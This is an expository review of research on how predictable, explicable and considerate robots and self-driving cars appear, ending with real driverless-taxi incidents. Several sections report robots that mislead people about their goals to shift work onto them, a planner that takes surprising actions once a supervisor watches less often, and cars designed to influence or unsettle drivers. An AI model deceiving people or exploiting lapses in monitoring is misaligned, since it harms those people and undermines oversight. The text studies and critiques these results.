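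The calculated probability of a right guess correlated at 0.87 with the share of people who guessed right. Part of this correlation probably comes from the number of possible orders left, since five targets allow 120 orders before the robot moves and only six after it has reached two. The layouts also favoured the predictable robots. Of 270 random layouts, the researchers considered only the 176 in which all three robots would take different routes, and from these they picked ones where predictability could increase the most. On ordinary errands, the shortest route may well also be the easiest to predict.

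After every ninth trial, participants said which robot they preferred to work with. The group that predicted before seeing any movement preferred the optimal robot to both others (p < .001), and people in that group called it "efficient" and "logical". The groups that had seen one or two targets preferred the 1-predictable robot to the optimal one (p < .001). Some people in these groups called the optimal robot "ineffective" or likened it to "a dysfunctional computer".

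These were different people, so no one had changed their mind about the robot. All three groups had seen the same complete routes by the end of each trial, but they had to guess at different points. They seem to have judged the robot largely by how well its actions up to that point helped them guess. One participant rightly suspected that the robot "might be the most efficient" but still found it frustrating.

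The 1-predictable robot got the opposite reactions. People who had to guess before it moved called it "random" and "confusing", while those who had seen its first one or two targets called it "sensible" and "smart". When participants ranked the robots at the end, the one-target group still leaned towards it over the optimal robot, but the difference was no longer significant (p = .27), while the two-target group still clearly preferred it.

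People liked the 2-predictable robot less than its predictability would suggest. Even those who had seen two targets liked it no better than the 1-predictable robot, and some complained of its "weird starting points". One would expect this, because the formula ignores how far the robot travels to reach its first targets. Fisac and colleagues suggest planning for a weighted mixture of values of t. Penalizing extra distance would also help.

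### Jamming sensors with a toy robot

Online participants had only guessed a robot's route on a screen, so Fisac and colleagues also tested teamwork in person with 14 people. A wheeled robot had to switch off five power sources, projected on the floor as circles. The third, fourth and fifth had sensors that would detect the robot unless the participant first jammed them by using a phone to steer a small toy robot into each one. Participants did four rounds with an optimal planner and four with a 1-predictable one. The layouts included some where online participants had predicted the optimal robot better, some where they had predicted the 1-predictable robot better, and some where they had predicted both about equally well. This mix makes the comparison fairer than the online one.

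People completed significantly more rounds with the 1-predictable robot (p < .001) and more often jammed the sensors in the right order (p < .01). Twelve of the 14 preferred working with it. They also rated the collaboration 0.87 points higher on average, on a questionnaire adapted from the one in the tea-making experiment. The team got more done even though the robot took a longer route, because the mission also depended on the human partner arriving first. A planner that minimises only the robot's distance has the wrong objective for that kind of job.

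### Planning for what people expect

Participants in these experiments understood the task accurately, because they could see every target and had practised finding short routes themselves. Observers often have a mistaken picture of the task, and then even a plan far more efficient than any alternative can look senseless. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to darken a bright room. It could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot can't easily move around, which its owner may not realise, breaking the bulbs might be the most efficient plan.

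Their planner therefore adds a charge for surprise and picks the plan with the lowest total:

cost of the plan + α × distance from the plan the human expects

At α = 0, only the robot's own cost counts. As α rises, the robot accepts more expense to do what people expect.

The distance is hard to measure because the expected plan is in someone's head. Zhang and colleagues assume that people understand a plan by assigning each action to some task, such as "collect" or "observe". An action that fits no task is inexplicable, and a plan's explicability is the share of its actions that fit one. A statistical model learns from examples labelled this way to predict the labels for new plans. In one example, a rover picks up a resource, moves off as if to observe something, then goes straight back. The move back gets no label because the rover seems to be going back and forth for no reason. In simulations,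 the researchers produced such movements by giving the rover hidden places to visit, much like the courtyard robot's drains.

The researchers also tested the planner on a real robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones, so the plan that took the least effort could seem needlessly long. Thirteen people watched videos of the robot solving eight problems. They could assign 78% of the actions to the task when the robot minimised its own effort, and 97% when it planned for explicability. Their ratings of how comprehensible the plans were rose from 6.92 to 9.65 out of 10 (p < .001). The researchers had chosen problems where confusion was likely. In 19 of the 23 training problems, the plan that took the least effort was also the most explicable.

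An explicable plan is sometimes as efficient as the best alternative. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated car that changed lane before switching on its indicator. Indicating first takes the same actions in a different order. Across 13 driving problems, the explicable plan was as efficient as the most efficient plan in six and less efficient in seven, and ten people rated it more explicable in all 13.

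The same paper describes a delivery robot that saves a trip by carrying a drink and an electronic device on one tray. People expected two trips, which is less efficient but avoids the risk of spilling the drink on the device. The robot's objective did not account for that risk. In this case the observers understood the task better than the robot did, and the extra effort in the explicable plan was partly needed to do the job properly.

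A person can find a robot's plan explicable and still be unable to tell what comes next. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls a plan explicable if it matches any of the plans the person expects, while a predictable plan must also narrow down how it could continue. The shortest watering route is perfectly explicable because the gardener would accept either order of the last two plants, but she doesn't know which order the robot is following.

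### Correcting the person's picture instead

A robot can also keep its most efficient plan and explain what people have misunderstood. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) treat an explanation as a set of corrections to a person's mental model that makes the robot's plan the best one in that model too. They look for the smallest such set.

One example is a mobile robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Someone who knows none of this will think that tucking the arm is wasted effort. Of these three facts, the person needs to learn only that the robot can't move until it has tucked its arm. Knowing that, they would have chosen the same plan.

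A minimal explanation can stop being enough once the person learns more about the robot's model. Suppose she then learns that the torso must also be down, but not that tucking lowers it. The plan now seems to be missing a step, and she needs the third fact as well. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever the person later learns about the model. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* also notes that several explanations can be equally short, and that users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

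*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with the same main title, tested the idea on people in a mock rescue. A robot inside a damaged building has an up-to-date map, while its commander outside has the map from before the disaster. In the first study, 22 students played the robot and explained its routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Students with no limit mostly marked every difference, but those who had to be brief mostly gave the minimal explanation. The short explanations the algorithm produces are therefore at least ones that people also come up with themselves.

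In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each route was the best available. They earned points for right answers and took a small penalty for seeing an explanation. Those who asked for one usually judged the route correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. This is weak evidence that the explanations increased trust, because the study had no group without explanations and people had a dozen rounds to get used to the robot.

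Participants asked for explanations less often when the route was the best one on their own map, but they still asked about a third of the time. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) argues that behaviour which fits a person's expectations should need no further explanation, but these participants evidently wanted some. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the effort of checking a route. Because checking takes effort, a person may not realise that a plan is optimal in her own mental model.

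The gardener already understands the task, so the robot cannot help her by correcting her view of it. It could announce "left plant next", but that would tell her its plan, not a fact about the task that she had missed.

### What each remedy costs

Planning for expectations can be cheap. In six sets of simulated rover problems, Zhang and colleagues' planner took 24.6 steps on average when it aimed for predictability, which also made its plans more explicable, and 23.1 when it didn't. In the rescue task, it was expensive, because the route the commander expected could mean clearing rubble that the robot would otherwise have avoided. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, report these averages:

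| Plan | Cost to the robot | Facts to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 8.5 | 1 |
| What the commander expects | 16 | 0 |

Switching from the most efficient plan to the balanced one means the robot has one and a half fewer facts to explain, but adds 3 units of plan cost, or 2 units per fact. Avoiding the last fact adds another 7.5. On these figures, the robot should explain everything if conveying a fact is equivalent to less than 2 units of plan cost, and do exactly what the commander expects only if it is equivalent to more than 7.5. These thresholds are rough because the averages come from different sets of problems, but they show why a mixture can work better than either remedy alone. The paper's planner finds such mixtures by minimising the number of facts explained plus a weighted measure of the robot's extra plan cost.

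Sometimes the expected plan is impossible and the robot has to explain something. In one of the paper's examples, rubble has blocked the commander's preferred route. The robot can clear a different passage and explain one fact, or take its own best route and explain three.

Explanation is impractical when the robot can't get a message through, as with a rover on Mars or a machine deep in a collapsed building with little bandwidth. It is also a poor choice when the listener is too busy. Kulkarni and colleagues warn that explanations add to a person's mental load, especially in critical work or when there are many corrections. Fisac and colleagues note that speech or text may be undesirable outdoors and in busy factories. A robot among strangers would also have to find out what each of them believes, because one correction won't work for everyone if their mental models differ as much as people's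 did for the two-armed robot HERB.

The robot can explain some things through its actions. If the commander sees it drive through a corridor she thought was blocked, she can infer that the corridor is clear. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) describes a planner that can choose between stating a fact and taking an action that reveals it. Explaining by action only works if the commander is watching and hasn't already stopped the robot.

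### Saving the surprises for later

A robot that works for the same supervisor many times could change its approach as she comes to trust it. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2021) model a supervisor who, as her trust rises, watches the robot less often and is less likely to stop an unexpected plan when she does watch. Their robot follows less efficient plans that she expects while trust is low, then switches to more efficient ones that would surprise her.

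With the rescue figures, the expected plan costs 16 and the cheapest costs 5.5 without any explanation. Suppose that the supervisor stops every surprising plan she sees, and that a stopped plan ends up costing 30. The surprising plan is then cheaper on average whenever she watches less than 43% of the time. (The full model also counts how each choice changes her trust.)

The saving depends on her not looking, but she trusts the robot because it has done what she expected, which tells her little about whether its surprising plans are any good. Confidence also may not make people more tolerant, since the people who supervised the shape-sorting arm were quicker to correct the competent robot. If supervisors of a reliable rescue robot react the same way, they may be quickest to stop its first surprising plan.

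## Self-driving cars that plan only for themselves

A supervisor who dislikes a robot's plan can stop it, but a driver who meets a self-driving car can't stop the car. She can brake, change lanes or hold her course, and the car can try to predict which she will do. The fully selfish car in the lane-swap experiment predicted the driver's response badly. A selfish car with a realistic model of the driver can do much better for itself, sometimes at her expense.

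### Planning around the other driver's response

Engineers have traditionally designed self-driving cars to predict where other vehicles will go and stay out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argue in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that this makes the cars defensive and hard to understand. Their planner predicts how a nearby human driver would respond to each plan the car could follow, then picks the plan with the best predicted result for the car.

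This puts one optimisation inside another. For any car plan u_R, the inner one finds the driver's best response, which is the set of actions that maximises her own reward R_H:

u_H\*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H)

The outer one searches over the car's plans and counts only the car's reward R_R:

u_R\* = the u_R that maximises R_R(u_R, u_H\*(u_R))

Game theorists call this a leader–follower game, or Stackelberg game. The car carries out the first step of the winning plan and then replans.

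To estimate the driver's reward, the researchers recorded one person driving in a simulator. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward function that makes the recorded behaviour most likely. The function gave weight to speed, heading, keeping to the lane, staying on the road and avoiding collisions.

Suppose a car wants to move into a lane where a driver is coming up just behind it. It has three plans, with these costs (lower is better):

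| Car's plan | Driver's best response | Driver's cost | Car's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in close | Brakes hard | 6 | 2 |
| Speed up, then merge with a larger gap | Eases off slightly | 1 | 4 |
| Drop back and merge behind | Holds her speed | 0 | 7 |

If the car cut in and the driver held her speed, they would collide, which carries a penalty of 100 for her. Braking carries a penalty of 6, so she brakes. The planner predicts this and cuts in. If a car with the same selfish objective assumed she would hold her speed whatever it did, it would predict a crash and not cut in.

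A better model of people can make a selfish car drive less considerately. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) argues that, across the field, selfish objectives did little harm while cars kept out of everyone's way, but matter more once a car can count on people to yield.

The nested planner also assumes that the driver correctly anticipates what the car will do over the next short stretch. It can therefore predict that she might have to brake, but not that she might be confused about what the car is doing.

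### Making a driver brake, move over or go first

Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner with ten experienced drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple simulator. In the baseline condition, the car earned reward for driving fast and avoiding collisions. In the other conditions, they added a reward for affecting the human driver in a particular way.

When rewarded for slowing the driver down, the car moved in front of her, and people drove significantly slower than in the baseline (p < .0001). When rewarded for shifting the driver to one side, it blocked two lanes, and people moved towards the third. When rewarded for letting the driver cross a junction first, it backed up slightly, and significantly more people went first (p < .0001). Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals.

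The experiment shows that the car could influence people, but it is weaker evidence about selfishness, because slowing someone down is a stranger objective for a car than getting home. Sadigh and colleagues also report that their planner cuts in when this gets the car to its goal sooner. The reversing car is different because, as Dragan explains, its reward was higher if the person went first, and it made that happen by yielding in an unusual way. The study measured speeds, positions and who crossed first, but not whether people found the car rude, polite or odd.

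A driver who sees a car reverse at a junction may well be puzzled. Suppose she thinks at first that there is a 95% chance the car is trying to cross as soon as possible and a 5% chance it is trying to let her go first. Each metre of reversing adds two metres to the car's trip across. Under the exponential rule for inferring goals, with β at 0.5 per metre, the chance that it is trying to let her go first rises to only about 13% after one metre of reversing, and to 74% after four. The participants may have gone first because the car's slight movement left them more room, which is the only reason the planner's own model contains, and not because they read the movement as an invitation.

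A car can also move to learn about another driver. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the planner adds a reward for becoming more certain about the driver, for example about whether she is paying attention. The car then inches forward at a junction to see whether it can go. Suppose the car's initial estimate is a 50% chance that she is attentive, and that an attentive driver would brake 90% of the time when the car moved and a distracted one 20%. If she brakes, the probability that she is attentive rises to 82%. The car would have learned much less by waiting.

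Probing drivers in this way worked significantly better than passively watching them. But to the driver, a car that creeps forward and stops could look much like the wavering car in the lane-swap experiment, although each movement has a purpose. She probably wouldn't guess that the car is testing whether she is looking at her phone.

### Charging the car for inconvenience

Sun and colleagues keep the nested planner and change what it optimises. Their car minimises

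own cost + λ × inconvenience

where λ sets how courteous it is. The inconvenience is the extra cost that the car imposes on the driver, compared with how well she could have done in some alternative:

inconvenience = max(0, driver's cost − driver's cost in the alternative)

In the merge above, the driver would have held her speed at no cost if the car had not been there. Her whole cost therefore counts as inconvenience, and the car's totals are:

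| Car's plan | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in close | **2** | 8 | 26 |
| Merge with a larger gap | 4 | **5** | 8 |
| Merge behind | 7 | 7 | **7** |

λ is the weight the car puts on the driver's inconvenience. A fairly small weight, just over 0.4, is enough to stop the car from cutting in, which is its rudest option. It defers fully, by dropping behind her, only once λ exceeds 3.

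Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with a model driver. The selfish car merged in front of the driver with a small gap, forcing the driver to brake. As λ rose, the gap widened until the driver no longer had to slow down. When both cars started slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind the driver. At a junction, the selfish car turned left across the driver's path, while the courteous car waited in the middle of the junction until the driver had passed.

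The choice of alternative can change who goes first. Sun and colleagues consider three: the car is absent, the car does everything it can to help the driver, or the car carries on as it was. In their test, the driver wants to turn right as the car approaches from her left. If the car carries on, she has to slow down. Suppose this leaves her 5 units worse off. Under the third definition, the car gets no penalty for going first, because she would also have to slow down in the alternative. It gets no credit for yielding either, so it goes first. Under the other two, going first adds a penalty of 5λ, and in the simulations the car let her turn.

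The second definition is also simpler than it looks. The driver can't do better than she would with a perfectly helpful car, so her inconvenience is never negative and the cut-off at zero has no effect. The formula then subtracts the same number from her cost under every plan, so the plan with the lowest total cost stays the same. The car makes the same choice as one that adds λ times her whole cost to its own. This is the selfishness factor α in another form, with λ = 1 equivalent to α = 0.5. Sun and colleagues worry that counting her whole cost rather than her inconvenience would make a car too cautious, but the two methods can differ only where the car could leave her better off than in the alternative.

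Their most courteous car might baffle an onlooker. An obstacle blocked its lane, so it had to use the oncoming lane, where the human was approaching. Another car was waiting behind it. With a high enough λ, the courteous car backed up to stop that car from pulling out in front of the human, then waited for her to pass. Its objective included her inconvenience but not that of anyone in the car behind. A passenger in that car would have seen the courteous car reverse towards them for no obvious reason, and might have called it aggressive or broken.

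Nobody rated these cars, so the simulations don't show that people would find them courteous. But Sun and colleagues also compared their models with 153 recorded lane changes on a Californian motorway. They fitted two models to 100 of the lane changes, one with a courtesy term and one without, then tested both on the other 53. The courteous model's paths were significantly closer to the drivers' own, and it left more space for the car behind. This suggests that ordinary drivers take some account of the people they merge in front of. They may also leave room to avoid being hit from behind, a risk that the selfish model represented only crudely, through distance to nearby cars.

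### Drivers who stop giving way

The model driver in a nested planner always responds to the same manoeuvre in the same way, but real drivers learn. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), 45 people online and 10 people in a simulator each met a car with such a planner 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car was rewarded for slowing them down without a collision, while they earned points for making progress.

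At first people often gave way to the car, but by the end the online participants chose to pass it significantly more often (p < .001), except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded in the first place. People in the simulator also got significantly further along the road in their last encounters than in their first (p < .001). They had learned what the car would do and stopped giving way to it. Better driving skill probably doesn't explain the change, because they had practised alone until they reached expert scores.

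As a remedy, the researchers propose making the car less predictable. It could add random variation to its actions, seek out situations that differ from earlier encounters, or keep people unsure of its objective, for example by leaving drivers uncertain whether it wants to avoid a collision. In a follow-up study, people crossed paths with a delivery drone 25 times, and the results suggested that unpredictable behaviour helped the drone keep its influence.

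This is the opposite of legible motion, and I don't expect anyone to welcome it on the road. A driver who can't tell whether a car would hit her may yield out of fear.

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. Their robot estimates how each person's strategy is changing and plans for those changes. In tests with 11 people and a drone, and 20 people in a driving simulator, it maintained its influence over more than 25 encounters better than earlier methods did. They also warn that a car that repeatedly merges in front of people may make them drive more aggressively, an effect that planning only a few seconds ahead would not account for.

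### Exploiting the assumption of rationality

People who assume a robot is rational infer its goal from its actions, and a robot that accounts for this can choose actions that mislead them about its goal. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, illustrate this with a person and a robot laying a table. Losey and Sadigh use "trust" to mean the person's assumption that the robot is only pursuing its objective and not trying to influence her, which is a narrower meaning than willingness to depend on it.

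In each of two rounds, either the person or the robot can bring up to two plates. Both gain 1 for each plate on the table, and each loses a personal effort factor times the square of the number of plates they carry in that round. The robot's factor is 0.2 and the person's is 0.25. If she knew the robot's factor, she would leave the work to it. It would bring two plates in each round and earn 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4), or 2.4, while she would earn 4.

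Instead, the robot brings one plate. A second plate would have added 1 to its reward and three times its factor to its effort, so she concludes that its factor is above one third. She thinks a robot that needs so much effort to carry plates needs help, so she brings two plates in the second round while it does nothing. Misleading her raises the robot's total from 2.4 to 2.8 and lowers hers from 4 to 2.

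Knowing that the robot may be trying to mislead her protects her only if she has some idea of the truth. If she starts out thinking that any factor from 0 to 1.5 is equally likely, the trick works even when she is suspicious. If she already thinks a low factor is more likely, she sees through the trick when she is suspicious but not when she trusts the robot.

Misleading someone doesn't always leave her worse off. In a simulation where a person and a robot pushed a table towards a goal, the robot first pulled it the wrong way, which convinced the person to take over. Both did better on their own objectives than when the robot pushed straight towards the goal. But if the person did not learn from the robot's actions, the wasted effort could leave the robot worse off.

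Losey and Sadigh then had ten volunteers use a keyboard to balance a pole on a moving cart while a virtual robot also applied forces. In five trials, the robot always helped. In the other five, it first unbalanced the pole, because its objective also rewarded getting the person more involved. In those trials, people took control for significantly more of the time (p < .001), but the pole stayed upright for less of the time (p < .05).

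| Average agreement (1–7) | Helpful robot | Unbalancing robot |
|---|---|---|
| I understood what the robot wanted | 5.45 | 5.05 |
| It wanted to keep the pole upright, as I did | 5.60 | 3.45 |
| I adapted to the robot | 3.75 | 5.10 |

The first difference is not significant, and the other two are (p < .01). People felt they understood the unbalancing robot about as well as the helpful one, but they tended to think it didn't want the pole upright, when in fact it did. They were partly right, since it also had a second aim that they didn't share. This is a small test of the theory, with ten people and a hand-written rule for unbalancing the pole. Still, it shows that behaviour that works against a robot's apparent goal doesn't have to look irrational, because people may credit the robot with a different goal and feel sure of it.

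### A car that drives as the person behind expects

A self-driving car could also include the other driver's expectations in its objective. Ozkan and Ma (2022), in *Trust-Aware Control of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Interactions with Human Drivers*, apply this to a car that a human driver is following. If the car planned only for itself, it would just keep a set time gap to the traffic ahead. They add a penalty for the difference between the car's planned acceleration and the acceleration the driver behind expects, which is the same kind of penalty for surprise that Zhang and colleagues used for robots that plan tasks.

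The car can't observe her expectations, so it estimates them with one of two methods. The simple method assumes she expects the car's current acceleration to continue. The other uses a neural network that predicts the car's acceleration from the recent movements of both vehicles. In a simulated highway trip, raising the weight on expectations from 0 to 1 increased the driver's final "trust level" from 38.1 to 49.5 with the simple method and from 44.4 to 53.4 with the network.

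These figures come from a computer model of a driver, so they don't measure any real person's trust. The model's trust was a running score that rose whenever the car's plan was close enough to the predicted one and fell otherwise. By construction, a planner that brings the two plans closer together will tend to raise the score. The score also has no upper limit, so it keeps rising on a longer trip with a predictable car. The simulations do show that the car can become easier to predict. With the network, the typical error in predicting its acceleration fell from 0.52 to 0.35 metres per second squared. Ozkan and Ma have yet to test whether a real driver would notice that or trust the car more for it, but they plan to study this with people in a driving simulator.

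### Inconsiderate or senseless

A driver who is cut off by a self-driving car heading for an exit can tell why it did so, and will probably think it rude. If she can't see the exit or any other reason for the manoeuvre, she may think the car has malfunctioned. The evidence fits both cases, but it fits the first much better.

In the lane-swap experiment, people rated the fully selfish car as less considerate than the balanced ones, even though its indicator and steering both showed where it was going. The evidence that self-interested agents can also look irrational comes mostly from robots that aren't cars, such as an efficient route-planner that people likened to a dysfunctional computer when they couldn't guess its next stop. But a hidden goal doesn't always make an agent look irrational, since people in the pole-balancing study inferred a wrong goal when the real one was hidden.

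None of these experiments showed people the same selfish manoeuvre both with and without its goal visible. A simulator study could have a car cut in front of drivers to reach an exit, with the exit sign visible to only half of them. It could then ask every driver why the car cut in, followed by how considerate its driving was.

Inconsiderate driving and confusing driving need different remedies. A courtesy term makes a car impose less on the driver whose inconvenience it counts, but it doesn't make the car's behaviour easier to understand. The car that reversed to block traffic, for example, was both very courteous and very confusing. A penalty for surprising other drivers doesn't necessarily make a car considerate, because a car can cut in without surprising drivers who have come to expect it from self-driving cars.

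## Driverless taxis among human road users

The makers of driverless taxis don't publish their cars' objectives, so outsiders have to work out from a car's behavior how much weight it gives to other road users. The selfish cars in the courtesy simulations cut in, but researchers who study film of real self-driving cars have mostly found the opposite fault, that the cars stop when a human driver would have gone.

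### Stopping as the default

For *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of film from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts had shot from the back seats of self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of the clips. A family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. The car slows as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway and stays there for 11 seconds. Just as the family starts to cross, the car moves off, and they jump back onto the pavement. A passenger opens a window and shouts an apology, explaining that the car is driving itself.

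The family had good reason to step out. Suppose that after waving the car on, they thought there was a 30% chance the driver would insist on letting them cross. A driver who means to give way might sit still for 11 seconds 60% of the time, while one who means to go might do so perhaps 2% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the wait should have raised the family's estimate to 93%.

The car may have made a sensible inference too. A program that predicts people at a kerb will step out will stop for them, but the longer they stand still, the less likely it is that they mean to cross. If this car worked that way, it eventually treated the family's polite waiting as evidence that the road would stay clear. This is a guess, because the film shows the car's movements and not its calculations.

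Brown (2021) pointed out in *The halting problem*, an earlier talk on the same research, that these sudden halts don't break any traffic rule and are often the safe thing to do. However, they don't match the timing people expect. Human drivers pause to yield, so other people take a pause as an offer to go first. A driverless car that pauses for some other reason signals this offer unintentionally, which can lead to a stand-off where neither vehicle moves.

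Brown later wrote in The Conversation that the filmed cars most often responded to an unusual situation by stopping. Some of these situations were quite ordinary, such as a traffic cone slightly out of place or another driver who was slow to enter a junction. People clear up such misunderstandings with a gesture, the horn or a glance. The cars could not do this, and their software also classed everyone on foot simply as a "pedestrian", whether they were marching in a demonstration or running for a bus.

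On this account, the cars halt because they perceive too little and have no rule for what a pause means to others. A one-sided objective could make this worse. A car whose objective penalised collisions but gave no weight to delaying the people behind would also stop too readily, and people on the pavement would see no difference. Researchers could look for this by comparing how long cars hesitate with a queue behind them and on an empty road. If the queue made no difference, the objective would probably give little weight to delaying others.

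Close study of the videos in this sample can show how a misunderstanding unfolds but not how often it happens, because enthusiasts choose which drives to upload and may prefer strange or impressive ones.

### Inching forward at a four-way stop

At an American four-way stop, every approach has a stop sign and drivers are supposed to go in the order they arrived, but most nose forward while the previous car is still crossing. *Adventures in teaching self-driving cars* (Wei, 2013) quotes Burkhard Bilger's *New Yorker* account of Google's early self-driving car, which waited until the junction was completely clear and lost its place in line. At a busy junction, that wait could be long. If a car sets off every three seconds and takes four seconds to cross, the junction is not empty until the queues run out.

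A missing rule caused the problem in this case, and Google's engineers added one. At a robotics conference in 2011, Sebastian Thrun, who ran the project, and Chris Urmson, its technical lead, showed a car that gave way according to the rules of the road. If other drivers didn't give way, it moved forward a little to signal that it was about to go. According to *IROS gets earful on Google's self-driving cars* (2011), Urmson said that a robot car could not drive in the real world without this kind of programming.

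Thrun told Bilger that "the nudging is a kind of communication". A driver can also nudge to find out what another driver will do. When a driver starts to pull into a gap in the next lane, the driver behind the gap either closes it or drops back to let the first driver in. Sadigh and colleagues later rewarded their planner for learning about the other driver, and it produced a similar move on its own.

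In 2015, Urmson still considered the prototypes "a little more cautious than they need to be". Fortune (2015) reported that Google was redesigning them to cut corners, creep at stop signs and pause less often. Human drivers had rear-ended Google's cars in 12 of their 16 minor accidents, possibly because the cars were too cautious. A driver who expects the car in front to keep rolling may well hit one that stops. The figure is weaker evidence of this than it seems, though, because a car that rarely hits anything will mostly have accidents in which someone else hits it, and that can easily be from behind.

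Four-way stops were still a problem fifteen years after Urmson's talk. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes self-driving cars he has filmed in the United States. They drive up, stop, and take a very long time to decide whether to go. When they finally move, they sometimes start at the same time as another car and stop again, much as the robot and the pedestrian kept correcting for each other in the corridor. Other drivers can't tell whether the car is going.

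Inching forward works as a signal only if the car usually goes on to cross. A waiting driver can rely on the movement if the car crosses nine times out of ten after making it, but if the car stops again half the time, she can't tell from the movement whether it will cross.

Hannah Pelikan, who works with Brown and has filmed self-driving shuttle buses while riding on them, argues that traffic has no "time-out mode". When a bus stops because it is uncertain, other people still have to interpret the stop and react to it. She thinks a vehicle should detect when people are making room for it and then accelerate quickly.

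### The cyclist who balanced on the spot

In 2015, a cyclist named Gregg Tatum met one of Google's cars at a four-way stop in Austin, Texas. The car reached the line just before he did, so it had the right of way. Tatum did not want to unclip his shoes from the pedals, so he did a track stand, balancing on his stationary bicycle without putting a foot down. He told Crowe (2015), in *A Cyclist’s Encounter with an Indecisive Google Self-Driving Car*, that the car sat still for several seconds and then inched forward. When he rocked his handlebars to keep his balance, the car stopped abruptly. This happened three times, and the car was still not even halfway across. In his original forum post, which road.cc reprinted, he wrote that the "little dance" lasted about two minutes. Two people inside the car were laughing and typing on a laptop.

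Brad Templeton, a consultant who had once worked with Google's team, guessed that the car had mistaken the wobbling bicycle for an aggressive road user it should wait for, which would be a fault in perception or prediction. The Robot Report published his guess along with a reply from a Google spokesperson, who said the company could not look into this case, so the cause remains unconfirmed. If Templeton was right, this is a real example of a safety override that keeps tripping. The car would have decided to cross, but each wobble would have raised its estimate of the danger back above the threshold for stopping.

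In both versions of the story, Tatum said that he had felt safer with the self-driving car than he would have with a human driver. This suggests that odd behaviour does not always frighten people, though it is only one person's account. Tatum was also an experienced rider, cycling about 6,000 miles a year, and could see two testers inside the car. A plausible reason for his reaction is that the car stopped whenever he moved, which showed him that it had detected him. That is probably what a cyclist most wants to know about a car. The family at the kerb had the opposite experience, because the car they encountered began to move when they did.

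Some of road.cc's readers agreed with him. The car had behaved oddly, but nobody got hurt. One reader wrote that the episode might look funny but was the ultimate evidence of how safe the technology was. Another was uneasy about any machine that can't react to things its programmers hadn't foreseen.

### Stalled taxis and a dragged pedestrian

Google's project became Waymo, which now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, later removed the safety drivers from their taxis. When one of these cars stops for no obvious reason, nobody is at the wheel to wave other people past.

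In January 2023, six Cruise cars stopped at a San Francisco intersection for 20 minutes, two of them on the wrong side of the road, according to a social media post reproduced by Fortune (2023). The post described people who "didn't know what to do". Brown also cites local news reports of self-driving cars that blocked traffic when they overreacted to fog, which is extremely common there. In December 2025, three Waymos blocked one another on a San Francisco street. Zhou (2025), in *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, reports that one car was facing uphill and had a minor collision with another that was apparently pulling out of a driveway. Both stopped, and the third could not get past.

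A much more serious case came in October 2023, when a Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck. Cruise said its car detected a collision and stopped, then tried to pull over to avoid further danger. While pulling over, it dragged the person about 20 feet (6 metres). California suspended the company's licence after only two months of paid rides, and Cruise then halted its operations nationwide.

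Pulling over after a collision is usually a sensible rule, but it was disastrous here because the person was still in the car's way. Brown explains in *The Conversation* that a human driver who can no longer see the person they have hit knows that the person hasn't vanished, and gets out to check. The car seems to have lacked this knowledge. Pulling over would have made sense only if the person had been out of the way, so the fault was in what the car perceived and inferred, and a more considerate objective might not have prevented it.

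### Closed lanes, police signals and school buses

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited two recent incidents (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In one, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this to 5 November. In the other, a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to pass highway patrol officers carrying out a traffic break, in which police vehicles slow or hold back the traffic behind them.

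Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt at the construction site and that its cars had not hit anything. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets, which the order did not cover. Waymo had now halted freeway rides in California for the second time in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The restriction will stay until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

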